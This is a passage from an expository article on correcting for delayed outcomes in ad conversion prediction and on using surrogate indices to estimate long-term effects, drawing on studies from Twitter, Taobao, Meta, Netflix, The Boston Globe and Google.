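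Ktena and colleagues tested the corrections for a week, each on 1% of Twitter's traffic. Importance weighting raised revenue per thousand ad requests by 55% and the click rate by 23% compared with training on the uncorrected stream. The revenue figure probably overstates the benefit to advertisers, because the experiment ignored their budgets and, as the researchers note, revenue per request can rise if the system just shows more ads. A third correction had matched the other two in offline tests on stored data, but its training became unstable within two days of going live.

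### Waiting for a short time

Some outcomes arrive soon enough to be worth waiting for. *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021) combines a limited wait with the streaming method. The system holds each click for a set time before labelling it. If a sale arrives after that, the system adds a success as before.

Let q be the share of all clicks that convert after the wait. The stream then contains p successes and 1 − p + q failures per click, and the weights become

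success: 1 + q

failure: (1 − p)(1 + q) / (1 − p + q).

If the system doesn't wait, q equals p and the weights are the ones from Twitter. If it waits for every sale, q is zero and all the weights are 1. In the running example, a five-day wait reduces the future buyers stored as failures from 100 to 61 per thousand clicks. Estimating q requires a delay model fitted to past data, so the method again depends on delays staying stable.

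In *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) compared waiting for labels with training immediately, using 41 million ad clicks from Taobao, the Chinese shopping app. They replayed the log in 15-minute steps, training on each step and testing on the next. Purchases counted if they came within three days. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random click that converts above a random one that does not. The last column shows how much of the gap each method closed between a model that was never updated and one trained on final labels without delay.

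| Training method | AUC | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.7223 | 0% |
| Wait for final labels, update daily | 0.7381 | 47% |
| Failure at first, late sales added | 0.7437 | 64% |
| The same, with importance weights | 0.7443 | 66% |
| 15-minute wait, then importance weights | 0.7456 | 70% |
| Final labels without delay | 0.7556 | 100% |

Training immediately on imperfect labels closed 17 percentage points more of the gap than waiting did. The weights and the short wait together added only 6 percentage points. Five other published methods closed between 64% and 71% of the gap. On this data, frequent updates mattered more than the choice of correction. Luo and colleagues varied the wait after a click and got the best results at 72 minutes. These purchases happen quickly, so the results don't show what to do about sales that take months.

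### Updating a trained model without retraining it

When a sale arrives after its click has been labeled a failure, the most direct correction is to change the label and retrain the model, but this is slow. *Delayed Feedback Modeling with Influence Functions* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how retraining would change the model's parameters and applies that change directly. An influence function is a statistical formula for how a fitted model changes when the weight of a training example changes slightly. Correcting a label amounts to removing the click as a failure and adding it back as a success.

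For n training clicks, the parameter change Δ approximately solves

HΔ = (1/n) Σ [gradient with the old label − gradient with the new label],

where the sum runs over the corrected clicks. A gradient gives the direction in which an example's error increases fastest, so the right-hand side measures how strongly the new labels pull on the parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how much the model resists being moved in each direction. H has a row and a column for every parameter, which makes it far too large to invert in a big network. Ding and colleagues turn the equation into a minimization problem that they can solve in small batches. New clicks can enter the calculation too, as examples with no old label to remove.

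They tested the method on public data from the advertising company Criteo, using four network designs. On average, it achieved 85% of the AUC improvement from full retraining. The improvements are small in absolute terms. For the simplest network, AUC rose from 0.8353 to 0.8411, compared with 0.8419 after full retraining. In a timing test with one design, the update took 14.8 seconds, while training the original model took 1,351 seconds.

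The update worked less well as the gap between the end of the training data and the test grew. With a gap of 14 days, it achieved 61% of the gain from retraining. Chapelle's model did slightly worse than no correction, with an AUC of 0.8351 against 0.8369. The comparison favours the new method because it used sales that arrived during those 14 days, while Chapelle's model had only the original log. The influence update also cannot predict sales. It counts a click that will convert next week as a failure until then, just as retraining would. Ding and colleagues have not yet run an A/B test on live traffic.

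Results for Chapelle's model vary widely between studies. In tests by Ktena and colleagues, it performed almost the same as uncorrected training on Criteo's data but clearly better on Twitter's. Xue, Yang and Zhai (2026) reviewed 99 papers in *Conversion rate prediction in online advertising* and found similar disagreements across the field. Most of the papers measure prediction quality with AUC or log loss, and few measure whether the platform controls advertising costs or makes more profit. An advertiser therefore can't choose a correction from published rankings alone and has to test the candidates on data with its own delays.

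### One model for several time windows

Advertisers disagree about how long to wait before counting a conversion. A shop might want purchases within a day, while a games company might want players who reach a certain level within three days. Training a separate model for each period is expensive. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Interpolation*, instead use a model at Meta that already predicts conversions within one day and within seven days, and estimate the periods between them:

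P(T days) = (1 − α) × P(1 day) + α × P(7 days).

The factor α is the share of the conversions between day one and day seven that arrive by day T. With exponential delays at a rate β, it equals

α = (exp(−β) − exp(−βT)) / (exp(−β) − exp(−7β)).

In Meta's data, 15.7% of examples had converted after one day and 18.0% after seven. The researchers set β to 0.4, so for a three-day window α is 0.61 and the estimated conversion rate is 17.1%.

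The underlying model also reduces the wait by splitting the seven-day prediction in two:

P(7 days) = P(1 day) + (1 − P(1 day)) × P(days 2–7 | no conversion on day 1).

The one-day part can learn from clicks that are a day old, and only the rest has to wait a week for its labels.

The researchers measured prediction error as normalized entropy, where lower is better. For three-day conversions, interpolation scored 0.6103 and a dedicated model 0.6095. A benchmark that received its labels without delay, which is impossible in practice, scored 0.6082. For seven-day conversions, interpolation and the dedicated model both scored 0.6175, against 0.6156 for the benchmark. Interpolation was almost as accurate as six dedicated models and used a fraction of the resources. But delay was a minor problem here, because 87% of the week's conversions happened on the first day. The method also needs labels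 at both ends of the range, so it can't predict how many people will buy by day 30.

### Refunds as a second delay

A purchase is also an immature label if the customer can still return the product. Missing purchases make a recent ad look worse than it is, while missing refunds make it look better. Luo and colleagues predict the net conversion rate, which is the probability that a click leads to a purchase the customer keeps:

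P(kept purchase) = P(purchase) × (1 − P(refund | purchase)).

For example, if one ad has a purchase rate of 10% and a refund rate of 50%, only 5% of its clicks lead to a kept purchase. If another has a purchase rate of 8% and a refund rate of 10%, the figure is 7.2%. A system trained on purchases would prefer the first ad, even though the second leads to more kept purchases per click.

*Entire Space Cascade Delayed Feedback Modeling for Effective Conversion Rate Prediction* (2023) sets separate deadlines for the purchase and the refund, and trains offline. Luo and colleagues later built TESLA to learn continuously. It waits briefly after each click and again after each purchase, and applies the importance weights from elapsed-time sampling at both stages. Its ranking objective gives more weight to quick purchases, because users with high conversion rates tended to buy sooner.

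Predicting purchases and refunds separately worked better than predicting kept purchases directly. In a simple version of the system, the direct prediction was 24% too high on average, while the product of the two separate predictions was 4% too high. A direct model has to count both people who never bought and people who returned a purchase as failures, although they behave differently.

On the Taobao data, TESLA closed 81% of the gap to a model with undelayed labels, compared with 69% for the best earlier method. Little of the improvement came from the refund correction. Elapsed-time sampling alone had an AUC of 0.7546 for kept purchases. Adding the refund wait and weights raised it by 0.0009, letting the purchase and refund predictions share part of the network raised it by another 0.0024, and adding the ranking objective raised it by 0.0009. Most of the gain therefore came from the shared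 network, which uses purchase data to help predict the rarer refunds.

Waiting 15 minutes or less for a refund worked best, and a long wait could be worse than none. This reflects a dataset in which most refunds happened quickly. The main test counted only refunds within three days of purchase, and the researchers deliberately included more customers with high refund rates. TESLA still beat elapsed-time sampling when the limit was seven days, but the researchers did not test it in a live system.

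### What delay costs in theory

Even a perfect delay model can't prevent all the losses that occur before outcomes arrive. Researchers study these losses with bandit problems, in which a system repeatedly chooses one of several actions and observes only that action's outcome. The system's regret is the total it loses compared with always choosing the best action.

The simplest case is stochastic, where each action has a fixed but unknown success rate. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) shows that delay adds to the regret in this case. Suppose the two keywords produce sales on 0.2% and 0.8% of clicks, and every sale takes exactly 60 days. An advertiser who buys 1,000 clicks a day and splits them evenly will buy 30,000 clicks on the worse keyword before learning anything about sales, losing 180 sales compared with buying only the better one. After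 that, outcomes arrive as often as they would without the delay, so this loss happens only once, however long the campaign runs.

A time limit on outcomes can make the loss permanent. Ktena and colleagues describe bandit models in which the system never sees conversions that arrive after a fixed window. These models assume that all actions share a known delay distribution, so the window excludes the same fraction of each action's conversions. The actions keep their ranking, but the differences between them shrink and take longer to detect. If delays differ between actions, the ranking can change. With a 90-day window, such as Google's limit for click IDs, an ad with a 10% conversion rate and an average delay of 90 days would have a measured rate of 6.3%, while one with an 8% rate and an average delay of 30 days would have a measured rate of 7.6%. A system that ignored the difference in delays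 would prefer the worse ad for as long as it ran.

Delay also costs more when the environment changes. In adversarial problems, where outcomes can change arbitrarily from round to round, Joulani and colleagues find that delay multiplies the regret. Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, give the rate for K actions, T rounds and a fixed delay of d rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, regret grows as

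√((K + d) × T).

With 10 actions and a delay of 90 rounds, this is 10√T, compared with 3.2√T without delay. The extra loss keeps growing with the number of rounds.

Early signals can reduce this cost. Esposito and colleagues consider a system that immediately observes one of S possible states after each action, such as "no reply" or "booked a demonstration", and sees the outcome later. If each state leads to the outcome with a fixed probability, regret grows as

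√((K + min(S, d)) × T).

With six states, the 10√T in the example falls to 4√T. The states help only if there are fewer of them than rounds of delay, so that the system can learn what each one is worth. They can still help when how often an action leads to each state changes arbitrarily, but they do not improve the rate if the link between states and outcomes can also change arbitrarily.

*Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations* (2020) gives the example of book recommendations. A book's popularity may rise and fall, while the chance that someone who downloads it will read it stays the same. The system can then respond to a change in downloads without waiting to see who reads the book. Spotify's podcast recommender relies on a similar link between early signals and later outcomes when it updates its estimate of a show after each day of listening.

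In these models, the outcome depends on the action only through the state. Form fills in the keyword example don't meet this condition, so a system that treated all form fills as the same state would keep choosing keyword A even after all the sales data had arrived.

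## When can early signals stand in for a long-term outcome?

Early signals can stand in for a long-term outcome if they capture every way an action affects it, and if they predict the outcome as well after the action as before. In the keyword example, form fills alone don't meet both conditions, but several early measurements together are more likely to. In tests on job training and on changes to Netflix, early data predicted later effects fairly well, but in nine development trials it underestimated them.

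### The surrogate index

Suppose a streaming service changes its app for a random half of its members and wants to know how the change affects the share who still subscribe a year later. It can't wait a year, but it has records of how earlier members behaved in their first month and whether they stayed for a year.

Let X be what the service knew about a member beforehand, W whether the member got the change (1 or 0), S a set of early measurements such as hours watched, and Y the long-term outcome. The experiment has X, W and S, while the historical records have X, S and Y. Neither dataset records both W and Y, so the service can't directly compare long-term outcomes between members who got the change and those who didn't.

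Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, connect the two datasets with a prediction. The surrogate index is the expected outcome given the early measurements and prior characteristics:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].

The service estimates μ from the historical records, calculates it for everyone in the experiment and compares the averages:

estimated effect = average μ(S, X) with the change − average μ(S, X) without it.

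Companies often use judgment to decide how much weight to give each early metric. Here the weights depend on how well the metrics predict the long-term outcome Y. Spotify and YouTube have used users' early behaviour in a similar way to train their recommender systems.

### Three assumptions

The estimate equals the true average effect under three assumptions. In the table, Y(1) is the outcome a person would have with the change, and Y(0) is the outcome they would have without it. S(1) and S(0) are defined the same way for S. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of".

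| Assumption | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfounded treatment | W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)), given X | Among similar people, who gets the change has nothing to do with how they would respond |
| Surrogacy | W ⊥ Y, given S and X | For someone with known early behaviour, learning whether they got the change does not improve the prediction |
| Comparability | Y given S and X has the same distribution in both datasets | The same early behaviour leads to the same outcomes in the experiment as in the past |

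Randomization ensures the treatment is unconfounded, but the service can't check surrogacy or comparability when it needs the estimate, because the experiment has no long-term outcomes yet. It has to rely on knowledge of the product, or on older experiments whose long-term outcomes are now known.

Surrogacy fails if the change affects the outcome by a route that the early measurements miss. It can also fail if something unrecorded affects both the early measurements and the outcome. For example, keen members open the app more often and stay members longer. A notification that makes people open the app doesn't make them keen, so the historical link between opening the app and staying would overstate the notification's effect on how long people stay.

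Measuring more early signals reduces both problems. Athey and colleagues give the example of an index based only on clicks and fitted to data from informative ads, where clicks are often followed by purchases. The index would predict many purchases from a clickbait ad that gets clicks but interests no one in the product. Adding time spent on the advertiser's website would probably reduce the error, because people who clicked by mistake leave quickly.

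Comparability can fail even when the measurements are complete. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) describes how this might happen at a newspaper. If only dedicated subscribers read certain sections, reading them predicts that someone will stay. An offer that gets casual subscribers to read those sections would look better than it is.

Some failures of comparability do no harm. Let g(s) be the error in the index, meaning the true expected outcome in the experiment for people with early behaviour s, minus the outcome that the historical records predict. In a randomized experiment where surrogacy holds, the formula that Athey and colleagues derive for the bias reduces to

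true effect − estimated effect = average g(S) with the change − average g(S) without it.

If everyone in the experiment is five percentage points less likely to stay than the index predicts, the errors cancel in the comparison between the two groups. The estimated effect of the change being tested is wrong only if the error varies with early behaviour and the change affects that behaviour.

### When the index gets the sign wrong

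Suppose the streaming service tests a feature that automatically plays the next episode. It uses two early measurements, hours watched per week and days active per week. In its records, each extra hour goes with a 0.02 higher probability of staying for a year, and each extra day with a 0.05 higher probability. The feature adds 1.0 hours but reduces active days by 0.3, because people finish a series sooner. With a linear index, the predicted effect is the sum of each weight times the effect on that measurement:

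0.02 × 1.0 + 0.05 × (−0.3) = 0.020 − 0.015 = +0.005.

The service expects to keep 5,000 more members per million and launches the feature. But suppose it also leaves some members feeling that they waste their evenings, and this lowers the probability of staying by 0.008 without changing their hours or active days in the first month. The true effect is

0.005 − 0.008 = −0.003,

so the service loses 3,000 members per million. A larger experiment wouldn't reveal the mistake. It would only make the service more confident in the +0.005.

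The sign can also reverse if comparability fails. If an hour of automatically played episodes is worth half as much as an hour that members chose to watch, its weight should be 0.01 and the effect is 0.010 − 0.015 = −0.005, even if the whole effect passes through the measured signals.

Both cases are examples of the surrogate paradox: the feature raises the index but lowers the share of members who stay.

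Statisticians have begun to replace the all-or-nothing assumption with a range. *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach* (Fan, Manzanares and colleagues, 2026) calculates which long-term effects remain possible when the treatment and the outcome may still be related after accounting for the early measurements. In the example, an effect of −0.005 that bypasses the early measurements would erase the predicted gain, so the service should ask whether an effect of that size is plausible. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) uses other variables as stand-ins for unrecorded causes such as keenness.

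### A test on job training

Athey and colleagues tested the index on an experiment whose long-term result was already known. In the late 1980s, the research organization MDRC ran a randomized trial of GAIN, a California programme that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, 4,405 people could use the programme and 1,040 could not. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

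The researchers hid the later Riverside outcomes and tried to predict this figure. They used 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego as historical data, ignoring who had been in the programme there. They regressed each person's average employment over nine years on prior characteristics and on employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first few quarters, then applied the resulting index to Riverside. They compared the index's prediction with a naive forecast, which assumed that the average effect so far would continue.

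| Quarters of early data | Naive forecast | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |
| Measured effect over nine years | 6.4 | 6.4 |

Riverside pushed people to take any job quickly, so the effect was large at first and then faded. The naive forecast missed this decline. The index came close with six quarters of data, because it drew on people elsewhere with similar early records, who had often not kept their jobs. For earnings, it estimated a gain of $239 per quarter, against a measured $249 and a naive forecast of $327. The test is somewhat easier than it looks, because those six quarters also make up a sixth of the nine-year average being predicted.

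The index also reduced the standard error of the employment estimate by 35% compared with waiting for the full outcome. Much of what happens to someone over nine years has nothing to do with the programme or their early record. The index leaves out this variation, so if surrogacy holds, it can give a more precise estimate than the outcome itself.

With the hidden data restored, the researchers could check the assumptions. They tested surrogacy by asking whether being in the programme still predicted long-term employment among Riverside residents with the same early record. When that record covered one quarter, long-term employment differed by 5.2 percentage points between residents in the programme and those outside it. When it covered six quarters, the difference was 0.4 points and no longer statistically significant.

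Comparability failed because, with six quarters of data, long-term employment was significantly lower in Riverside, by 1.1 points, than among similar people in the other locations. The estimate may still have been accurate because this gap affected both Riverside groups and largely cancelled out.

The result still depends heavily on the assumptions. Six quarters of data are compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points without assuming surrogacy, and from −7.6 to +19.4 points without assuming comparability. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in past trials, so that someone evaluating a new job programme could start with those that worked for similar programmes.

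### Two weeks against two months at Netflix

Technology companies run enough experiments to test the index many times. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, used 200 Netflix tests of personalization algorithms, with 1,098 new versions between them. Their outcome was a member's average daily value on a metric over 63 days. The index used only the same metric on the first 14 days:

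predicted average = β₀ + β₁Y₁ + β₂Y₂ + … + β₁₄Y₁₄,

where Y₁ is the value on day 1 and the weights β come from past data. The researchers fitted the weights to the same members' behaviour before the test, or to data from a similar test.

The index led to the same statistical conclusion as the 63-day data about 95% of the time. Most versions had no significant effect by either method, which inflates that figure, so the launch decisions are more informative. Of the versions that would have launched based on the index, 79% also had a significant positive effect after 63 days. These launches would have included 65% of the versions that would have launched based on the 63-day data, and none that were significantly harmful by day 63.

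Zhang and colleagues argue that the time saved can justify missing a third of the good versions. Netflix would need to run a little over 50% more tests to make up for the missed ones, and two-week tests could in principle allow up to 300% more tests. The argument assumes that extra tests require few resources, that the company has enough ideas to test, and that the gains from separate launches can be added together.

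As in the job-training test, the early data is part of the outcome, here 14 of the 63 days. The 63-day measurement is also noisy, so some of the disagreements may come from errors in that measurement. Neither method would detect the harm if a version began to drive members away in the fourth month.

### Why tests reach different conclusions

The method did worse in a harder test. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, applied it to nine long-running randomized trials in development economics. The index underestimated positive long-term effects by an average of 0.05 standard deviations, whichever way they fitted it. Its estimates were still precise, with standard errors about half the size of those from the actual long-term outcomes. The researchers attribute the bias to missing surrogates and to errors in the prediction model.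 They found no sign that models that predicted better in the historical data had less bias, but they found some evidence that the bias was smaller for simpler programmes.

The disagreement with Netflix may come partly from what the studies measured. At Netflix, the average difference between the index and the 63-day result was almost zero, but that can happen even if the index shrinks effects. If an index halves every effect, its average error is negative when the true effects are mostly positive, as in the development trials. When half the effects are positive and half negative, the errors can cancel out. The Netflix index also found significant effects less often than the 63-day data, even though its estimates were less noisy. The researchers call this surprising, but it would be expected if the index made effects look smaller than they were.

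The studies also differed in how closely the early data resembled the outcome. Netflix predicted the average of a metric from early values of the same metric, and the job-training study predicted employment mainly from earlier employment and earnings. A development programme can work through health, schooling, savings or family decisions, and an early survey may miss some of these.

A surrogate estimate can overstate the true effect, so it would be unsafe as a general rule to treat it as a reasonable lower bound, as Bernard and colleagues suggest. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) describes how this can happen when earlier successes led to further investment. Suppose a software company gave its most active new customers a dedicated adviser, and the advisers increased later spending. In the historical data, this spending will appear to result from early activity.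 A new feature that raises activity will then seem more valuable than it is, unless its users also get advisers. The paper proposes correcting the historical data for the effects of the later investments before fitting the index.

How long the treatment lasts also matters. The standard index predicts what happens after a treatment such as a job-training course ends. A new recommendation algorithm stays in place and can keep affecting people after the experiment stops measuring them. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* shows that the standard index is biased in this case unless the continued treatment has no further effect. The paper proposes predicting next period's behaviour from current behaviour and whether the person still has the treatment, then repeating the step until the distant period is reached. In two WeChat experiments with more than a million users each, this method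 reduced the bias by an average of 60% compared with two simple forecasting methods.

### Many noisy measurements

Noise in the early measurements can also make estimates too small. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, assume that a treatment affects the outcome only through something unobserved, such as satisfaction. Clicks, session lengths and purchases each reflect satisfaction plus noise. Regressing the outcome on one of these proxies gives a weight that is too low, because part of the proxy's variation is noise.

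With k equally good proxies and independent noise, the index recovers a share

k × var(S) / (k × var(S) + var(e))

of the true effect, where var(S) is the variance of satisfaction and var(e) the variance of the noise in each proxy. With one proxy, this is the same ratio as in the simple version of Goodhart's law. If the noise has four times the variance of satisfaction, one proxy recovers 20% of the effect, four recover 50%, 16 recover 80% and 36 recover 90%. Proxies that are useless alone can therefore be valuable together.

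Ordinary regression handles dozens of overlapping proxies badly, because it can give two near-identical metrics large weights of opposite sign. The researchers recommend ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimize

squared prediction error + λ × (sum of squared weights).

The penalty spreads the weight across similar proxies. It also shrinks the estimated effect further, because λ increases the denominator of the share above, as extra noise would. With a well-chosen λ, the gain in stability outweighs the added bias.

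In simulations with five hidden factors, ridge regression became nearly as accurate as observing the outcome directly as the number of proxies grew. Keeping only the 10 proxies with the largest regression weights worked worst, and it got worse with more proxies because some had large weights by chance. Another test used the GAIN data to predict employment in the ninth year. Adding earnings and welfare receipt to past employment improved the ridge index but not ordinary regression. These predictions used 16 to 32 of the 36 quarters, so they show little about very early prediction.

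More proxies help only if together they cover all the important ways a change affects the outcome. Suppose a change raises retention by 0.02 through enjoyment and lowers it by 0.03 through a loss of trust, for a true effect of −0.01. If a company has many proxies for enjoyment and few for trust, its index might recover 90% of the first effect and 50% of the second, and predict 0.018 − 0.015 = +0.003. Adding ten more measures of enjoyment would push the prediction further above the true effect. The method also misses effects that don't act through the hidden factors.

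### Choosing proxies from past experiments

Raising a metric that predicts which users will stay may not make more users stay. A better test than prediction is whether past changes that raised the metric also raised the long-term outcome.

Comparing results across experiments brings back some of the same problem. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, show why, using tests with M users in each of two groups. If by chance more keen users land in the treatment group, that group will have both higher engagement and higher retention, even if the change did nothing. Across many tests,

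covariance of estimated effects = covariance of true effects + 2 × covariance across users / M.

The last term can be substantial even in tests as large as Netflix's. In the default settings of the researchers' simulation, which they chose to resemble online experiments, each group has a million users and the two terms on the right are equal, so half of the apparent relationship between the proxy and the outcome is noise. With 100,000 users per group, the noise term would be ten times the true one. Running more tests of the same size doesn't remove this noise, because each new test adds the same kind of error.

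Chou and colleagues build on earlier work at Netflix that estimates the covariance of the true effects separately from the noise. In principle, one can measure how the two metrics vary together among users within a group and subtract that contribution. Netflix used such estimates to build a new proxy as a weighted sum of several metrics.

To decide whether to adopt the proxy, the researchers asked how much the outcome would have improved if the company had used the proxy to make its past decisions. They divided the users in each test into several parts, picked a winner using all but one part, and measured the outcome in the part left out. They repeated this until each part had been left out once. Because a version often wins partly by luck, measuring its gain on the same users used to pick it would overstate the improvement.

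They applied this to 123 past tests. The existing rule launched the version with the largest significant gain in the old proxy. A new rule launched the version with the largest gain in the new proxy, provided that its gain in either proxy was significant. The new rule would have increased the total gain in the outcome by an estimated 33%, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.09. That is weak evidence by the usual standard, but the rule was easy to introduce, and Netflix adopted it. It looked far better than a rule that used the new proxy alone when the users were not split, but the two were about equal when the users were split.

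This approach avoids the surrogacy assumption because it uses measurements of the long-term outcome itself. It needs many past tests in which the company measured that outcome, and it works only if future changes resemble past ones. A company that has just started testing a new kind of product has to use an index instead.

### Discounts at The Boston Globe

Yang and colleagues used a surrogate index to decide which digital subscribers of The Boston Globe should get a discount. The newspaper wanted to maximize revenue over three years but didn't want to wait that long to learn from its first trial.

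In August 2018, the newspaper cut the price from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks for 806 of about 45,000 subscribers in a sample. The researchers assigned the discounts at random, but gave subscribers who seemed likely to cancel a higher chance of getting one. If a subscriber would have stayed anyway, the discount costs the newspaper $15.52. It pays for itself if it extends subscriptions by an average of just over two weeks at full price. Early revenue is a poor proxy here because it includes the whole cost of the discount but little of the benefit.

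The index predicted long-term revenue from six months of payments and from the number of articles each person read in 20 sections of the website. The researchers then estimated how much each subscriber would be worth with and without the discount. For a subscriber with characteristics x and an action a, they calculated

score = m(x, a) + (μ − m(x, a)) / π(a | x),

where m is a model's prediction of the index, μ is the subscriber's actual index value, and π is the probability with which the experiment assigned the action. They added the second term only for the action that the subscriber had received. It corrects the model's errors and gives more weight to rare assignments, so the unequal chances of getting a discount don't bias the result. A second model learned to pick the action with the highest score. It would have given the discount to 21% of subscribers, for a projected gain of $40 per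 subscriber over three years (95% confidence interval $10 to $75).

Once 18 months of actual revenue were available, the researchers compared ways of choosing discounts. Using an index with at least two months of data detectably beat giving no discounts, but using revenue from the first one to six months did not. One month of data was too little for the index because the discount lasted eight weeks, so subscribers had not yet reacted to the price going back up. A policy trained on the actual 18-month revenue earned an estimated $8 more per subscriber than one trained on the six-month index. The difference was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval included a loss of up to $24 per subscriber from using the index. The two policies made the same choice for 72% of subscribers.

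An index can work well for deciding who gets a discount even if it gets the size of the effects wrong, because it only has to predict whether the discount gains or loses money on each type of subscriber. If the index predicts a gain of $10 where the true gain is $40, the newspaper still makes the right offer. If it predicts a gain where the truth is a $3 loss, the mistake costs $3. Wrong offers are most likely for subscribers on whom the discount has almost no effect, where they cost the least.

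*Doing More with Less* argues that an index of early signals can be a better training target than the long-term outcome, even when that outcome is available. Over years of repeated purchases, unexplained differences between customers add up and obscure the effect of a single offer. A model trained on total spending may therefore fail to learn which customers respond to the offer.

In July 2019, the newspaper used the learned policy to select subscribers for a second experiment with about 95,000 people and six offers, including a gift card and a simple thank-you email. It left some of the selection random so that it could keep learning. The policy trained on the new data would send about a quarter of subscribers only the thank-you email, give about half one of the two smallest discounts, and send most of the rest nothing. Its projected gain was $30 per subscriber. The projected extra revenue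 from the two experiments together is $4–5 million over three years. These figures are predictions from the index, and only the 18-month comparison used actual revenue.

### Fewer ads on Google

Google used early measurements to change how many ads it shows. Adding ads to a page of search results raises revenue at once, but each extra ad tends to be of lower quality than the ones before it, according to *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post about Google's research. People gradually learn to look at and click on ads less. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) call this ads blindness in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. They call the opposite effect, in which people learn from good ads to pay more attention, ads sightedness.

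Suppose showing more ads raises revenue by 6% in a two-week test but eventually makes people 8% less likely to click. Long-term revenue is then 1.06 × 0.92 ≈ 0.975 of its old level, a loss of about 2.5%, even though a standard test would show a 6% gain.

To measure the learned part, Google showed two groups of users the same ads on the same day. One group had been seeing the new number of ads for weeks, while the other saw it only that day. Any difference in how often the groups clicked therefore had to come from what the first group had learned. Repeating the comparison over time shows how quickly people change their habits and where the effect is likely to level off.

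These studies take months, so the team used them to build a model that predicts the long-term change in clicking from metrics available in a short test, including ad quality. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that Google then gave ad quality more weight in its auction and cut the number of ads on mobile search pages by 50%. Unlike a surrogate index fitted to historical records, Google's model was fitted to long-term effects measured in randomized experiments, so keen users who both click more and search more can't create a false relationship. However, someone has to run the long experiments first, and run new ones when changes to the ads or to users' habits make the old relationship unreliable.

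## How do rare and noisy outcomes limit the correction?

Even after the delayed outcomes arrive, they may be too few to learn from, other causes may hide the effect of the action, or the records may be wrong. More data helps with the first two problems, although the amount needed can exceed the number of customers a company has. It doesn't help when the records are wrong.

### Too few sales

In the keyword example, A produced 1 sale from 50 leads and B produced 4 from 20. The measured rates are 2% and 20%, but the 95% confidence intervals are wide, roughly 0 to 11% for A and 6 to 44% for B. The data are still fairly good evidence that B's leads are better, because if leads from both keywords were equally likely to buy, a difference this large would occur only about 2% of the time.

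However, a bidding system pays for clicks, and B gets fewer leads per click. With 500 clicks on each keyword, the interval for sales per click is about 0 to 1.1% for A and 0.2% to 2.0% for B. At a target of $400 per sale, the right bid could be anything up to about $4.40 for A and from about $0.90 to $8 for B.

A power calculation gives the amount of data needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

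n = 7.85 × (v₁ + v₂) / δ²

cases, where v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the outcome in the two groups. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p). Detecting the difference between 0.2% and 0.8% sales per click takes about 2,170 clicks on each keyword, over four times as many as the advertiser bought. Detecting the difference in form fills, 10% against 4%, takes only 280. The advertiser can therefore learn the misleading ranking with about an eighth of the clicks it needs to learn the right one.

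For rare outcomes, precision depends mainly on the number of successes. With k sales, the standard error of the conversion rate is about 1/√k of the rate itself, so estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 100 sales. An advertiser with 10 sales a month would need ten months to reach 100 sales, and longer to reach 100 for each keyword.

### Outcomes with many other causes

An outcome can be plentiful and still contain little information about the action. Suppose 90% of a streaming service's members renew, and a new algorithm changes this by 0.1 percentage points. The variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so each group needs

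7.85 × (0.09 + 0.09) / 0.001² ≈ 1.4 million people.

Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many users. Chou and colleagues point out that even the largest companies have a limited number of users to divide among many simultaneous tests.

A smaller test also exaggerates the effects it detects. With 100,000 people per group, the service would detect this improvement about one time in nine. The measured gain would have to be at least 0.26 points, 2.6 times the true gain, to be statistically significant.

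The effect of one recommendation is far smaller. If the 0.1-point gain comes equally from 100 improved recommendations per member, each adds 0.001 points. Detecting an effect 100 times smaller takes 10,000 times as many people, or 14 billion per group, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. Maystre and colleagues describe the same obstacle at Spotify, where one recommendation is a tiny part of a 60-day experience and listeners' behaviour varies a lot regardless of it.

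Even large advertising experiments have this problem. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analysed 25 field experiments with major US retailers and brokerages. Most reached millions of customers, and together they covered $2.8 million of advertising. The median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide, so a typical experiment could not distinguish a campaign that lost half its cost from one that earned a 40% profit.

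The reason is that individual sales vary enormously compared with a campaign's cost per person, as an earlier version, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), also explains. The researchers found that the standard deviation of sales was commonly ten times the average. Suppose customers spend $10 on average with a standard deviation of $100, the shop keeps half of each sale as profit, and a campaign costs $0.20 per person. The campaign breaks even if it raises sales by $0.40 per person. Distinguishing this from no effect takes about 980,000 people per group. Distinguishing a 10% return from breaking even takes 98 million per group, because the difference in sales is only $0.04 per person. Pooling thousands of experiments, as Wernerfelt and colleagues did at Meta, can give a precise average across campaigns, but an advertiser still can't tell whether its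 own campaign is profitable.

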